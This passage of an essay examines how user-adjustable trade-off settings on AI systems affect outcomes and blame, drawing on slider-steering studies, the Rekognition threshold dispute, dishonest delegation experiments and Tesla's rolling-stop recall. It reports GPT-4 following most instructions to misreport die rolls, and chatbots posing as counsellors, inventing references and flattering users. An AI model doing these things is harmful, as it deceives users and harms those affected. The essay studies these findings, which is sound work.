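A working slider can have almost no effect if the two qualities it balances barely conflict. When Lee and colleagues replaced the summary measure with another, their model gave nearly identical summaries at every setting, and even separately trained models barely differed. The two measures ranked pairs of summaries in the same order 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, so increasing one quality barely reduced the other. The measures for harmlessness and helpfulness gave the same order only 26% of the time, so a slider between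 those qualities would have more of a trade-off to control.

### Asking in words or training for it

Many commercial controls rely on written instructions, so it matters whether a model can follow weights that someone types in. Luo and colleagues compared this approach with training, using Qwen3-8B to trade helpfulness against humour at six settings. They tested three methods that involve training for the purpose and several that don't.

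In the trained models, each change in the weights brought a fairly regular change in the results. Their scores were generally lower than those from prompting, perhaps because the test questions differed from the ones they had trained on. But prompting spread the results unevenly and gave users less control over the balance. A deployer who writes "80% cautious, 20% helpful" into its instructions may therefore get good answers with some other balance. Lee and colleagues similarly found that weighted prompts barely changed the answers of a model that hadn't been trained to follow weights. Given the same prompts, a model with that training covered four to five times as much range, even on a pair of objectives it hadn't trained on.

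MATO, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, needs no training and changes the user's weights while the model is writing. It estimates how well the reply so far has served each objective and adjusts the weights by the rule

new weight ∝ user's weight × exp(−score so far / τ)

before making them add up to 1 again. Suppose a user asks for an even balance of expertise and accessibility, and the first half of the reply scores one point higher for expertise. With τ set to 1, as in their experiments, the weight on expertise drops from 0.50 to 0.27 and the weight on accessibility rises to 0.73. The number τ determines how far the system may depart from what the user asked for, and the developer chooses it.

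The adjustment is meant to stop one objective from crowding out another. On a small model, switching it off lowered the average score from 2.99 to 2.88 out of 5. But with the adjustment on, a log of the user's setting would show 0.50 throughout, even though the system had used other weights for much of the reply.

All four studies used fairly small open models and relied mainly on scores from other models. He et al. acknowledge that human judges would have provided stronger evidence. The results show what developers can build, but they don't measure how well the controls in any commercial product work.

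### Common scales and visible results

The obvious way to address the problem of units is to put every measure on the same scale. In the example, the developer could rescale each objective so that the lowest-scoring reply gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The caution scores become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the helpfulness scores become 1, 0.67 and 0. Doubling either set of scores before rescaling then makes no difference, and a man who sets w to 0.5 gets the answer with caveats in either case.

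That works, but the developer has to decide which replies to include when it sets the scale. Suppose it adds a reckless reply that scores −1 for caution and 0.5 for helpfulness. The caution scale now runs from −1 to 1, and the three original replies get 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At w = 0.5 their totals are

full answer: 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80

caveats: 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.73

refusal: 0.5 × 0.00 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50

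The man gets the full answer. The assistant would never give the reckless reply, which totals 0.22, but including it makes the other three look more alike on caution and so reduces that objective's influence.

Experiments confirm that rescaling has side effects. Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix with and without a step that adjusts each score for its average and spread within a group of replies. The step gave users a better range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness on all four models. On the maths task it helped two models and hurt the other two, and on the rewriting task it hurt both models tested. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that the step can give too much influence to an objective on which the replies hardly differ. On the largest model, it also removed three reversals from the privacy score but left five of the eleven settings with identical results. The developer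 therefore had to choose between more consistent changes across the settings and a different result at every setting.

A better reply is to stop showing people weights. Hayes and colleagues would show decision-makers the expected results of each policy, and a developer could do the same for each position of a slider, reporting how many times in a hundred questions about other people's symptoms the assistant named an illness without a warning, named one with a warning, or refused. The man could then choose the results he wanted without knowing anything about the scores. I expect this would solve most of the problem with units, and with refusals counted separately, users would also see that a high "caution" setting mostly produced disclaimers.

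Results can describe only what the developer has built and counted, however. A table of refusals and warnings wouldn't show the vague reply that no weight selects, and it would include the colleague's privacy only if somebody had decided to measure it. The developer would still choose the objectives, measures and menu, and it would also decide:

- which replies to use when setting a common scale
- whether users choose weights or minimum levels
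- which weights the model practises on
- how far the system may depart from the user's weights while it writes

Karouzos and Aletras say that, because users can turn harmlessness down, developers should test the available settings for harmful replies before release and restrict them where necessary.

### What control shows about responsibility

The setting doesn't determine a fixed share of the assistant's behaviour, such as 40%, because how much the user or the developer controls depends on what the other has done. In the invented example, the man can get any of the three replies by moving the slider if the developer's scores stay fixed, but the developer can also produce any of the three by changing the units while the slider stays at 0.5.

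A developer can make a slider powerful or almost useless, as the variants of LambdaMix show, while a user can't change how the developer measured caution or trained the model. The developer is therefore the right party to ask why a setting produces a particular kind of reply. That doesn't make the developer blameworthy, since it may have had good reasons for a refusal at 0.5. It also doesn't excuse a user whose slider works as well as the one on the maths task, since he can change the result a great deal.

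Investigators could test whether the setting contributed to a particular harmful reply by putting the same question to the same version of the model at other settings, several times at each because replies vary. If the harmful reply appeared about equally often at every setting, the user's choice would do little to explain it. If it appeared only beyond a certain point, the user's choice would be one of its causes, and so would the developer's decision to offer those settings. If the model runs only on a company's own servers, the company would have to keep the old version and let investigators test it.

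## Whether people understand and use the settings

A slider can greatly change a system's behaviour even if most users don't know the slider exists. The father in the medicines example found his slider and moved it, but nobody had told him what it did and he had no easy way to check. It is fairer to hold people responsible for a choice if they knew they had it, understood it and could change the result. Most of the evidence on these three conditions comes from older contexts, such as pension plans, face recognition and social media feeds, and much less comes from AI assistants.

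### Leaving the default alone

People who never open a settings menu get the defaults somebody else chose. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who had to opt in to something with people who got it unless they opted out. The default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Where the choice was yes or no, people were about 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option if it was the default. If 30% of users would turn on a cautious mode that was off by default, an effect of that size would mean that 57% of users would have it on if it was on by default.

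The results behind that average varied widely. Of the 58 sets, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the reverse. Defaults had more influence when people saw them as advice from whoever set them, or as something they already had. If a user leaves a setting alone because she thinks the developer recommends it, the developer can't fairly treat the result as her own independent choice.

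*The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an earlier experiment on organ donation. When donation was the default, 82% of people agreed to it, compared with 42% when the default was not to donate. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. This suggests that most people were willing to donate and that the non-donation default concealed it. A developer that wanted to know what its users preferred could likewise ask them to pick a setting before they started.

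Later studies have found that defaults have smaller and less consistent effects. *The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which defaults had more influence on quick decisions and little or none on slower ones. Someone who opens a chat window to get an answer probably spends little time on the settings, so a default may affect them more than it would affect someone filling in a pension form at home.

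Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work. Nudges are small changes in how a choice is presented, and defaults are one kind. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) discusses a reanalysis by Szászi and colleagues that corrected for journals' preference for publishing positive results and put the average effect of nudges close to zero. It also warns that a single average is a poor guide to any particular nudge. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for the same publication problem and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, but they advised caution because the results varied so much. Because of that variation, their 27-point figure is a fair summary of past experiments but can't reliably predict the effect of any one slider.

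Their search for studies ended in May 2017, before today's AI assistants existed. Developers can see in their logs how many users ever change a setting, but little of this data is public. Sam Altman gave related figures in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. He wrote that the share of people using a reasoning model each day had risen from 7% to 24% among ChatGPT Plus subscribers and from under 1% to 7% among free users. Plus subscribers previously had to pick a reasoning model from a menu, but with GPT-5, ChatGPT could switch to reasoning automatically. The models had changed in other ways too, so the default may not explain the whole increase. Still, before the change, more than nine in ten Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model on a typical day, although the menu offered one.

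### Amazon and the 80% threshold

In 2018, Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued publicly about who was to blame for results produced with a default setting. Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, compared a photo with a database and reported any match that scored above a confidence threshold, which customers could change from the default of 80%. Lowering the threshold produces more correct matches but also more false ones.

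The ACLU used the default match settings when it tested Amazon's Rekognition. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the group built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and searched it for every member of the House and Senate. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. The test cost $12.33. According to the ACLU of Northern California, an independent expert verified the results, and the test mirrored how a sheriff's department in Oregon was using the service.

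Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. BGR's *Amazon's Response To Its Mugshot AI Labeling Congressmen As Criminals* (2018) reports the company's argument that nobody should throw away an oven because the wrong temperature could burn a pizza. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a spokesperson who said that 80% confidence was acceptable for photos of hot dogs, chairs and animals, but that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) excerpts a blog post in which Amazon recommended 99%, a day after the ACLU published its results. Amazon also said that it had repeated the test with a larger database and the stricter threshold, and that the false matches had disappeared.

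Users can choose a poor setting by following the vendor's own instructions. According to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*, Amazon and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, published instructions in June 2017 that set the threshold for finding people in arrest photos at 85%. A police force that followed them would have used a threshold that Amazon later called too low.

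Amazon's advice to police remained confusing. In early 2019, AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* repeated that police should use a 99% threshold and treat a match as only one element of an investigation. It added that Amazon had received no reports of police misusing the service. But *About-Face*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, reported that Amazon had privately encouraged police to use lower thresholds for investigative work. Amazon had also helped Washington County develop a system that listed the most likely matches, however low their scores. The company at first defended this, then returned to recommending high thresholds. In June 2020, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and in 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely.

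The "80%" figure was easy to misread as the chance that a match is correct. POGO explains that the score is only for comparing possible matches within one system. The ACLU's search made about 13.4 million comparisons (535 members of Congress with 25,000 photos each) and produced 28 false matches. That is only one error in roughly 480,000 comparisons, but it gave about one member in 19 a false match. At the same rate, comparing the members with 250,000 photos would have produced about 280 false matches. An officer who saw only "80%" couldn't have worked this out, but Amazon could have shown customers how many false matches to expect from a database of a given size.

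Amazon reported that false matches fell to zero in its own results at a 99% threshold, but not how many people in the database the system missed. A stricter threshold misses more of them, so a police force needs both figures to choose a setting. Amazon was right that its customers could change the threshold, but it had also chosen the default.

### Reading a trade-off

People can know about a setting and still misunderstand the trade-off behind it. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a better display would help. The researchers used records of 3,000 defendants, half white and half African American, to build models that predicted who would reoffend. Users could move a threshold to trade wrongful detentions against wrongful releases. They could also trade total errors against disparity, defined as the gap between the groups in wrongful detentions or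 in wrongful releases, whichever was larger. At one threshold, cutting the disparity from 158 people to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651.

The analysis covered 286 people recruited online. One group used a version of the tool that showed each defendant as a coloured dot, another used a version that gave the same results in words, and a third answered the questions without any tool.

| | Correct answers about trade-offs |
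|---|---|
| No tool | 36.7% |
| Coloured dots | 55.8% |
| Text | 65.6% |

Both versions clearly helped, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. But people who used the text version still got about a third of the answers wrong, even though they could see the results as they answered and earned a small payment for each correct answer. Each person answered only two questions, so the percentages are a rough measure of understanding.

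People who used the tool answered many more questions correctly than people who hadn't, but they didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher. A developer would therefore learn little about users' understanding by asking them to tick a box saying "I understand this setting".

The participants also differed on the trade-off between errors and disparity; 21.8% chose the model with the least disparity and 16.8% the one with the fewest errors. If judges varied as much, a defendant could be rated high-risk under one judge's settings but not under another's. Some participants also trusted the predictions less after seeing how easily the settings changed them. One said that people could adjust the tool to produce almost any results they wanted.

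An experiment with an AI writing assistant suggests that information can also change people's behaviour without improving their understanding. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short pieces each, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept or ignore. Some participants first saw a chart of "the AI's values", such as the importance of family and religion. The researchers had made the chart by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

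AI suggestions made up 36% of the text by people who saw no chart and 24% of the text by people who saw the chart without first answering questions about their own values. This difference was statistically significant, but it is less certain because the test seems to have counted each person's two pieces as independent. Two other groups answered the questions first, and one of them saw its answers beside the AI's. Neither group relied on the AI significantly less than the people who saw no chart.

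Gao and colleagues didn't claim that the chart measured the assistant's values accurately. When they checked the suggestions, most were neutral on the values in the chart. People who saw the chart wrote more of the text themselves, though it had told them little about the suggestions they were getting. They couldn't change the values in the chart, so the experiment tested a warning and doesn't show how people would use a setting. A similar notice on a developer's slider could make users more careful, but the developer couldn't then assume that they knew what each position did.

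### Telling whether a control worked

A user who understands a setting may still be unable to tell whether it has done anything. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people an experimental social media feed with some controls that worked and others that acted at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often took responsibility, even if the control was random. A company could therefore offer a control that does nothing, and users might like it and blame themselves for the results.

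Real controls can be weak too. *Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla Foundation, 2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed Mozilla's browser extension to test whether YouTube stopped recommending videos like the ones they had rejected. It compared YouTube's buttons with one that sent YouTube no feedback. The most effective, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%. YouTube objected that it had never meant these controls to remove whole topics or viewpoints. Someone who pressed "Not interested" could easily have expected more, because nothing in the label shows how much the button does.

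A more recent system, described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), gave users much more influence. It let people reorder their own feeds on X (formerly Twitter) using sliders for 19 values, including tradition, wealth and equality. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and each slider ran from −1 to 1. The system ranked posts by their total scores, weighted by the slider settings.

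The researchers then showed people two unlabelled feeds side by side, one ranked by X and the other by values, and asked which was which. Guessing would be right half the time. In the first experiment, with 141 people, they ranked each values feed by one value that mattered to the participant, and people identified it in 76.1% of trials. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves and were right 63.4% of the time. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one.

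These percentages make recognition look more common than it probably was, because they include lucky guesses. Suppose that people either recognised their feed with certainty or guessed. If s is the share of trials in which they recognised it, the second experiment gives

s + (1 − s) / 2 = 0.634

so s is about 0.27. On the same assumption, people recognised their feed in about 45% of trials if they had moved one slider and 23% if they had moved more. Real recognition isn't all or nothing, but the calculation shows how often people may have missed the effect of their own settings.

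They missed it even though the sliders changed the feeds a great deal. The new order of posts had an average correlation of 0.06 with the original, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. In Vaccaro and colleagues' experiment, people were satisfied with controls that had no real effect. Users' impressions are therefore poor evidence of whether a control works. Ordinary users would probably do worse than the participants, since they wouldn't have a second feed for comparison.

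People's slider settings were also a poor guide to what they cared about. One participant valued nature but turned that slider down because she expected arguments about it on X to bring out the worst in people. Another turned up "achievement" to get more posts about AI. Anyone who read a log of these settings as a statement of values would have misunderstood both participants. The sliders could also reorder only the posts that X's own algorithm had already selected.

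Users can test an AI assistant more easily than a feed, because they can repeat a question at different settings. But they would first need some reason to suspect a problem, and a father who has just been told what dose to give has no obvious reason to ask again at another setting.

An assistant could also have a control that does almost nothing by accident, like the written weights that Lee and colleagues gave to a model that hadn't been trained to use them. A deployer might read a few sensible replies and conclude that its instruction had worked, even though the model would have given much the same replies without it. The experiments on feeds suggest that people could make this mistake with assistants, but they don't show how often people do.

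### Deployers who know more

However, many trade-off settings are meant for organisations, which can meet these conditions better than a parent. A hospital or a police force can employ specialists, question the developer and test a system on its own cases before relying on it. Yu and colleagues also interviewed six people with long experience of criminal justice. All six identified the trade-offs correctly and answered the questions without difficulty. Courts may also expect more of a knowledgeable buyer than of a consumer.

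This is a good reply as far as testing goes. The ACLU spent $12.33 on the test that found Rekognition's false matches, and a police force could have run the same test before its first search. A deployer that skips that test has a much weaker excuse than the father, who couldn't have tried thousands of questions on the assistant before asking his own. The deployer can also compare error rates across many cases, whereas he saw a single answer.

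But people can be experts in their own work and still know little about a particular control. Yu and colleagues began looking for their six experts at a conference on fairness in machine learning, so the experts probably knew more about such trade-offs than most judges do. Police officers may understand investigations very well, but that wouldn't help them decide whether to believe Amazon's 85%, 95% or 99%. A developer that gives expert customers bad advice is still responsible for it, although the customers are also responsible for relying on it without testing it.

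A deployer's expertise also doesn't mean that the people affected by its decisions have agreed to the trade-off. A police force that knowingly accepts more false matches to find more suspects takes on more responsibility for that choice, but a woman whom officers stop because of a false match did not agree to it.

A developer that wants to rely on its customers' expertise could check that they have used it. Amazon could have given police no default threshold. It could also have blocked searches of arrest photos until a force had tried several thresholds on photos of known people and seen how many false and missed matches each one produced. The force would then have known that the setting existed and how much changing it affected each kind of error.

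## How a trade-off setting affects honesty and blame

The father in the medicines example moved a slider without knowing what it did. Other people may have a good idea what a setting does and choose it because they want the system to break a rule for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a dial that let people trade accuracy for profit. Most people who used it asked for at least some dishonesty.

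### Ten die rolls and a dial

In Study 1, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported them for money, earning 1 cent for a one, 2 cents for a two and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35. An honest report therefore earned 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it, using one of three controls:

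- **Rules:** for each number the die could show, they wrote down the number the program should report.
- **Training data:** they chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes too high, or all sixes.
- **Dial:** they picked one of seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 801 people but let them choose whether to delegate. The table includes only people who delegated, except in the group that had no program to use.

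| Who or what reported the rolls | Honest people in both studies | 95% confidence interval, Study 1 | 95% confidence interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Program with rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Program with training data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Program with dial | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The dial set a target total between 35 and 60, and the program changed rolls at random until they added up to it. Köbis and colleagues counted "maximize accuracy" as honest, "maximize profit" as full cheating and the five positions in between as partial cheating. If the steps were equal, someone who moved the dial one notch away from accuracy gained about 4 cents and was counted as partially cheating.

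Under this strict coding, a person who set the dial at random would have had a six in seven chance of being counted as a cheat, which is close to the share of participants who were. But if they had all chosen at random, only one in six of those cheats would have picked "maximize profit". The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half did. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of the categories.

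Some people might not have realised that "accuracy" was the only honest choice. The researchers therefore ran another version with the ends of the dial labelled "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and got similar results.

In Study 2, about half the participants delegated regardless of which control they had, although more had been expected to delegate when the control was vaguer. Those who used the dial were much less honest than those who wrote rules. Study 1 is better evidence that the dial caused this difference, because its participants could not choose whether to delegate.

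### Why more people cheated with the dial

Köbis and colleagues attribute the results to what they call the moral cost of cheating. People often pass up dishonest money because they don't want to think of themselves as dishonest, or have others think it. To cheat by writing rules, participants had to tell the program to misreport specific rolls, such as reporting a one as a six. With the dial, they could ask for profit without telling the program how to misreport the rolls.

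This explanation fits the order of the results, but there is little direct evidence for it. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% even with rules. The researchers hadn't predicted this drop, and vagueness can't explain it. They also asked people how guilty and responsible they felt, and found no clear pattern in the answers.

In a supplementary experiment, people chose between agents after seeing what each had reported for past rolls. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Clatterbuck and colleagues want developers to publish a track record for each option on a menu, which would help honest users choose well but could also help dishonest users find the setting they want.

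People who wrote their own instructions cheated less than those who used a dial. The 390 people in Study 3 told a human and a chatbot, in their own words, how to report the rolls. About 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, based on what the writers said they intended. Independent raters put the figure at 40%, still well below the roughly 85% of people who cheated with the dial. The researchers found no evidence that people asked chatbots to cheat more often than they asked humans.

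Participants who typed instructions could have been as vague as the dial, and they knew cheating was possible because they had watched videos with examples of honest and dishonest instructions. But they had to choose their own words, whereas the researchers had already written "maximize profit" on the dial. The ready-made label may have made profit easier to request, or made the request seem acceptable. Comparing the studies can't show which, because Study 3 used different people and a different procedure.

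People and models can refuse a written instruction, whereas the program behind the dial in Study 1 could not, so the only check on cheating there was the user's conscience. The researchers paid 975 other people to carry out the written instructions as the writers had intended. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that when an instruction asked for full cheating, 42% of human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, the figures were 26% and 61%. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's instruction that explicitly banned false reports. General reminders about fairness were much less effective with the newer models in the study, though all the models are now old.

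In the die-roll studies, nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating, and no other participant lost anything. People might cheat less if a customer would lose hundreds of dollars, or more if they could gain more themselves. Few commercial controls are as openly about profit as this dial was, and neither end of a slider from "cautious" to "helpful" is dishonest. The result applies better to a shop that can set its sales assistant to favour sales over accuracy than to the father, who gained nothing from a wrong dose.

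### Punishing people who delegate

Köbis and colleagues studied what people asked machines to do, but didn't ask observers whom they blamed. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured blame by letting people pay to punish one another. The participants were students in Zurich, who played in groups of four for points worth 3 Swiss francs each.

One player, the leader, could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the leader and a deputy and 1 each for two receivers. The leader could also hand the decision to the deputy, who then had to choose. One of the receivers could spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. In another version, the leader could delegate to a computerised die with a 40% chance of an unfair split. In another, the leader could choose the fair split or delegate, but couldn't choose the unfair split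 directly.

| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from leader | Average points taken from deputy |
|---|---|---|
| The leader chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The leader delegated and the deputy chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The leader delegated to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The leader couldn't choose it directly, delegated, and the deputy chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating to the deputy spared the leader about 70% of the punishment for an unfair split. Leaders seem to have expected this. When receivers could punish, 56% of leaders delegated, compared with 17% when receivers couldn't. In a version with ten rounds, receivers didn't learn to punish leaders more, and leaders delegated more often in the later rounds.

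A developer that lets users choose a setting resembles the leader, and the user resembles the deputy. The receivers punished mainly the deputy, even though they knew that the leader could have guaranteed a fair split. The leaders were therefore not laundering responsibility, which involves hiding one's part in a decision. If people judge AI companies in the same way, users may take most of the blame even when the company is open about the setting.

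A user who hands a task to software is more like the leader who delegated to the die and still received most of the punishment. But a die has no settings, and people may treat a chatbot as more of an agent.

The experiment also made the deputy's choice unusually easy to condemn. Deputies knew exactly what each split would do and gained four points by being unfair. The father did not have that knowledge and made no such gain, so observers might judge him less harshly. The receivers who assigned the blame were also the victims of the unfair split, and a judge or a neighbour might divide it differently.

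### A culpable choice that someone made easy

Most people who used the dial in Study 1 did something wrong. They could have chosen accuracy, which was not hidden from them and would have cost them at most 25 cents. They also had little reason to think the program could raise their pay honestly, because the only way to earn more from the same rolls was to report them falsely.

People were assigned at random, so those who got the dial were probably no less honest than the others to begin with. Out of 100 such people, about 5 would cheat when reporting the rolls themselves, 25 when writing rules and 85 when using the dial. A developer that knew these figures and chose the dial over rules could expect about 60 more of every 100 users to cheat. Each of those users would be to blame for cheating, and the developer for making it so easy without a good reason.

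Bartling and Fischbacher measure each player's responsibility for a bad outcome by how much that player's action raised its probability, as a share of the total rise. In their experiments, this measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal payoffs or on the players' intentions.

Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to offer a dial or to make people report the rolls themselves. Before the developer decides, the probability that a given user will cheat is halfway between 5% and 85%, or 0.45. Offering the dial raises it to 0.85, and a user who then cheats raises it to 1. The shares are

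developer: (0.85 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.73

user: (1 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.27

Another observer might assume that every product of this kind has a dial. She starts from a probability of 0.85, so the developer's share is 0 and the user's is 1. The developer has done the same thing in both cases, but the second observer never considered that it could have built something else.

When used to decide who deserves blame, however, the measure oddly assigns each person less responsibility the more people a control tempts. Yet a false report is just as false whether 5 or 85 people in 100 would make it. Bartling and Fischbacher proposed the measure to predict punishment, and it works better for that than for excusing users.

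Outside the laboratory, a user who chooses "profit" may have a better excuse. Köbis and colleagues mention rental software whose marketing promised "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", and which US authorities later accused of illegal price-fixing. A landlord can want higher rents without wanting to break the law, and may not know how the software sets them. The developer is much better placed to know, so saying that the landlord chose profit is a weaker excuse than the landlord's claim that he asked only for profit.

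Köbis and colleagues recommend that developers avoid controls that let people claim not to know how a machine will interpret their request. They also suggest always giving people the option to do the task themselves, perhaps as the default. In both Study 3 and the tax experiment, 74% of the people who had tried delegating said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

### Choice and sympathy for victims

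A slider may also affect how people judge someone who gets hurt, because it encourages them to think of what happened as a choice. *The unanticipated interpersonal and societal consequences of choice* (Savani, Stephens and Markus, 2011) reports five studies on the effects of having the idea of choice in mind. In two of them, it made North Americans more likely to blame victims and less sympathetic to disadvantaged people.

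*The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (Madan, Nanakdewa and colleagues, 2020) describes one method of getting people to see behaviour in terms of choice. Participants watched a video of a man or woman spending an evening at home. Some pressed a button whenever they thought the person made a choice, which gave them practice in seeing the evening as a series of choices. Others watched the same evening but pressed the button whenever the person touched an object. The review also reports that people who had made trivial choices felt less empathy for a poor child, who had little or no control over his situation.

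That finding matters for third parties such as the daughter, because a news story about her father's slider might make readers less sympathetic to her even though she chose nothing. The studies didn't involve AI, so this is only a possibility. It also may not apply everywhere, since Savani and colleagues found that thinking about choice didn't reduce empathy among Indians. Cappelen, Fest and colleagues (2020) describe holding people responsible for the consequences of their choices as a fundamental moral ideal in Western societies, but say its interpretation has long been politically contested.

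Madan and colleagues also cite research on mothers who had left their jobs to stay at home. Those who saw leaving as their own choice were less likely to recognise workplace discrimination as a source of inequality. A father who thinks only about his own choice of setting might likewise overlook the company's choice to offer it.

### Whom chatbot users blame

In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about manipulative replies. Each person discussed 11 situations, comparing a manipulative reply with a neutral one. If they thought a reply was manipulative, the interviewer asked who was responsible, giving the company, the model and the user as examples.

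Whom participants blamed depended on the kind of manipulation. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, 8 blamed the model, 2 blamed the user and 2 blamed nobody. When it produced a list of academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. More people, 6, blamed the user for excessive flattery. One participant said that users were partly responsible because they "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

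Some participants divided the blame between the company and the model. One of them thought the company's disclaimer put it in a "grey area", even though a disclaimer doesn't change what the chatbot does. A record of the user's chosen setting might have a similar, perhaps stronger, effect because the user would have done more than ignore a warning.

Shi and colleagues recruited 34 people through social media, a sample that can't show how the public would divide the blame. Their participants judged chatbots whose behaviour no user had set. Few of them blamed the user for the fake counsellor, but more might have done so if the user had first moved a slider from "cautious" to "supportive".

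### Testing who gets the blame

None of these experiments varied who chose an AI system's setting. To find out how that affects blame, researchers could give several groups the same story about the father and his daughter, changing only a few facts. In one version the father sets the slider, in another the advice firm sets it for all parents, and in a third the developer fixes the assistant's behaviour and offers no slider. The daughter gets the same wrong dose in every version.

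The stories should also vary whether the setting made any difference, following the design of Gural's *Choice making and difference making in the perception of control*. She asked 291 university students to imagine themselves causing or living through a bad event, and varied separately whether they had a free choice and whether the choice affected the outcome. In the father's story, half the readers would learn that the assistant would have asked the child's age if set to "cautious", and the other half would learn that it would have stated the same dose at every setting.

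Finally, half the readers in each group would learn that the developer had found the problem in testing and could have fixed it. Readers should rate the father's, the firm's and the developer's blame on separate scales. If they had to divide 100 points, they couldn't blame the father more without blaming someone else less. They could say separately who should pay the hospital bill.

If a setting makes responsibility clearer, readers should blame the father more when he chose it, but only if his choice changed the answer. If the setting hides the developer's part, readers should blame the developer less when the father chose it, even if it had no effect on the answer. In that case, telling readers about the developer's tests should reverse at least some of the shift in blame. If it doesn't, requiring developers to publish such facts would do little to protect users from unfair blame.

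Readers who rate an invented story have nothing at stake, so a second experiment could use real money. One player would choose whether a second player reports die rolls through rules or through a dial, and the two would share any gain from false reports. A third player would lose the same amount and could pay to punish either of them. The researchers could compare how often the first player offered the dial when punishment was possible and when it was not. If players offered it more often when they could be punished, this would suggest that people hand over a setting partly to avoid blame.

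## How regulators, courts and contracts assign responsibility

Regulators and courts can consider only the questions the law gives them, whereas people in an experiment can blame anyone they like. A traffic court asks who was driving, while a vehicle safety regulator asks whether the car has a defect. The setting a driver chose may therefore matter a great deal in traffic court and hardly at all to the regulator, and both the driver and the manufacturer can be responsible for the same manoeuvre. Tesla's driving profiles are an example.

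### The recall of an optional feature

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla software that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. In October 2020, Tesla gave a test version to a limited group of drivers. One of its functions let a car roll at up to 5.6 mph through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver has to halt.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets out when this could happen. The driver had to have enabled the function in the profile settings. The car had to be moving slowly enough, in good visibility, at a junction where every road had a limit of 30 mph or less, and it had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The driver controlled only the profile setting, while Tesla had chosen the other conditions and built the system that checked them.

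The filing doesn't name the profiles that allowed rolling stops. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* names two, "Average" and "Assertive", whereas Claims Journal (2022) mentions only "Assertive" and says drivers had to opt in to it. The Drive is probably right, because it describes the notice the car displayed for each profile. If so, a driver could have got rolling stops by choosing a profile whose name suggested ordinary driving. "Assertive" also kept a smaller gap to the car in front and changed lanes more often, according to CarExpert's *US authority issues recall for Tesla's rolling stop feature*, so an investigator couldn't tell from a log showing "Assertive" which of these behaviours the driver had wanted.

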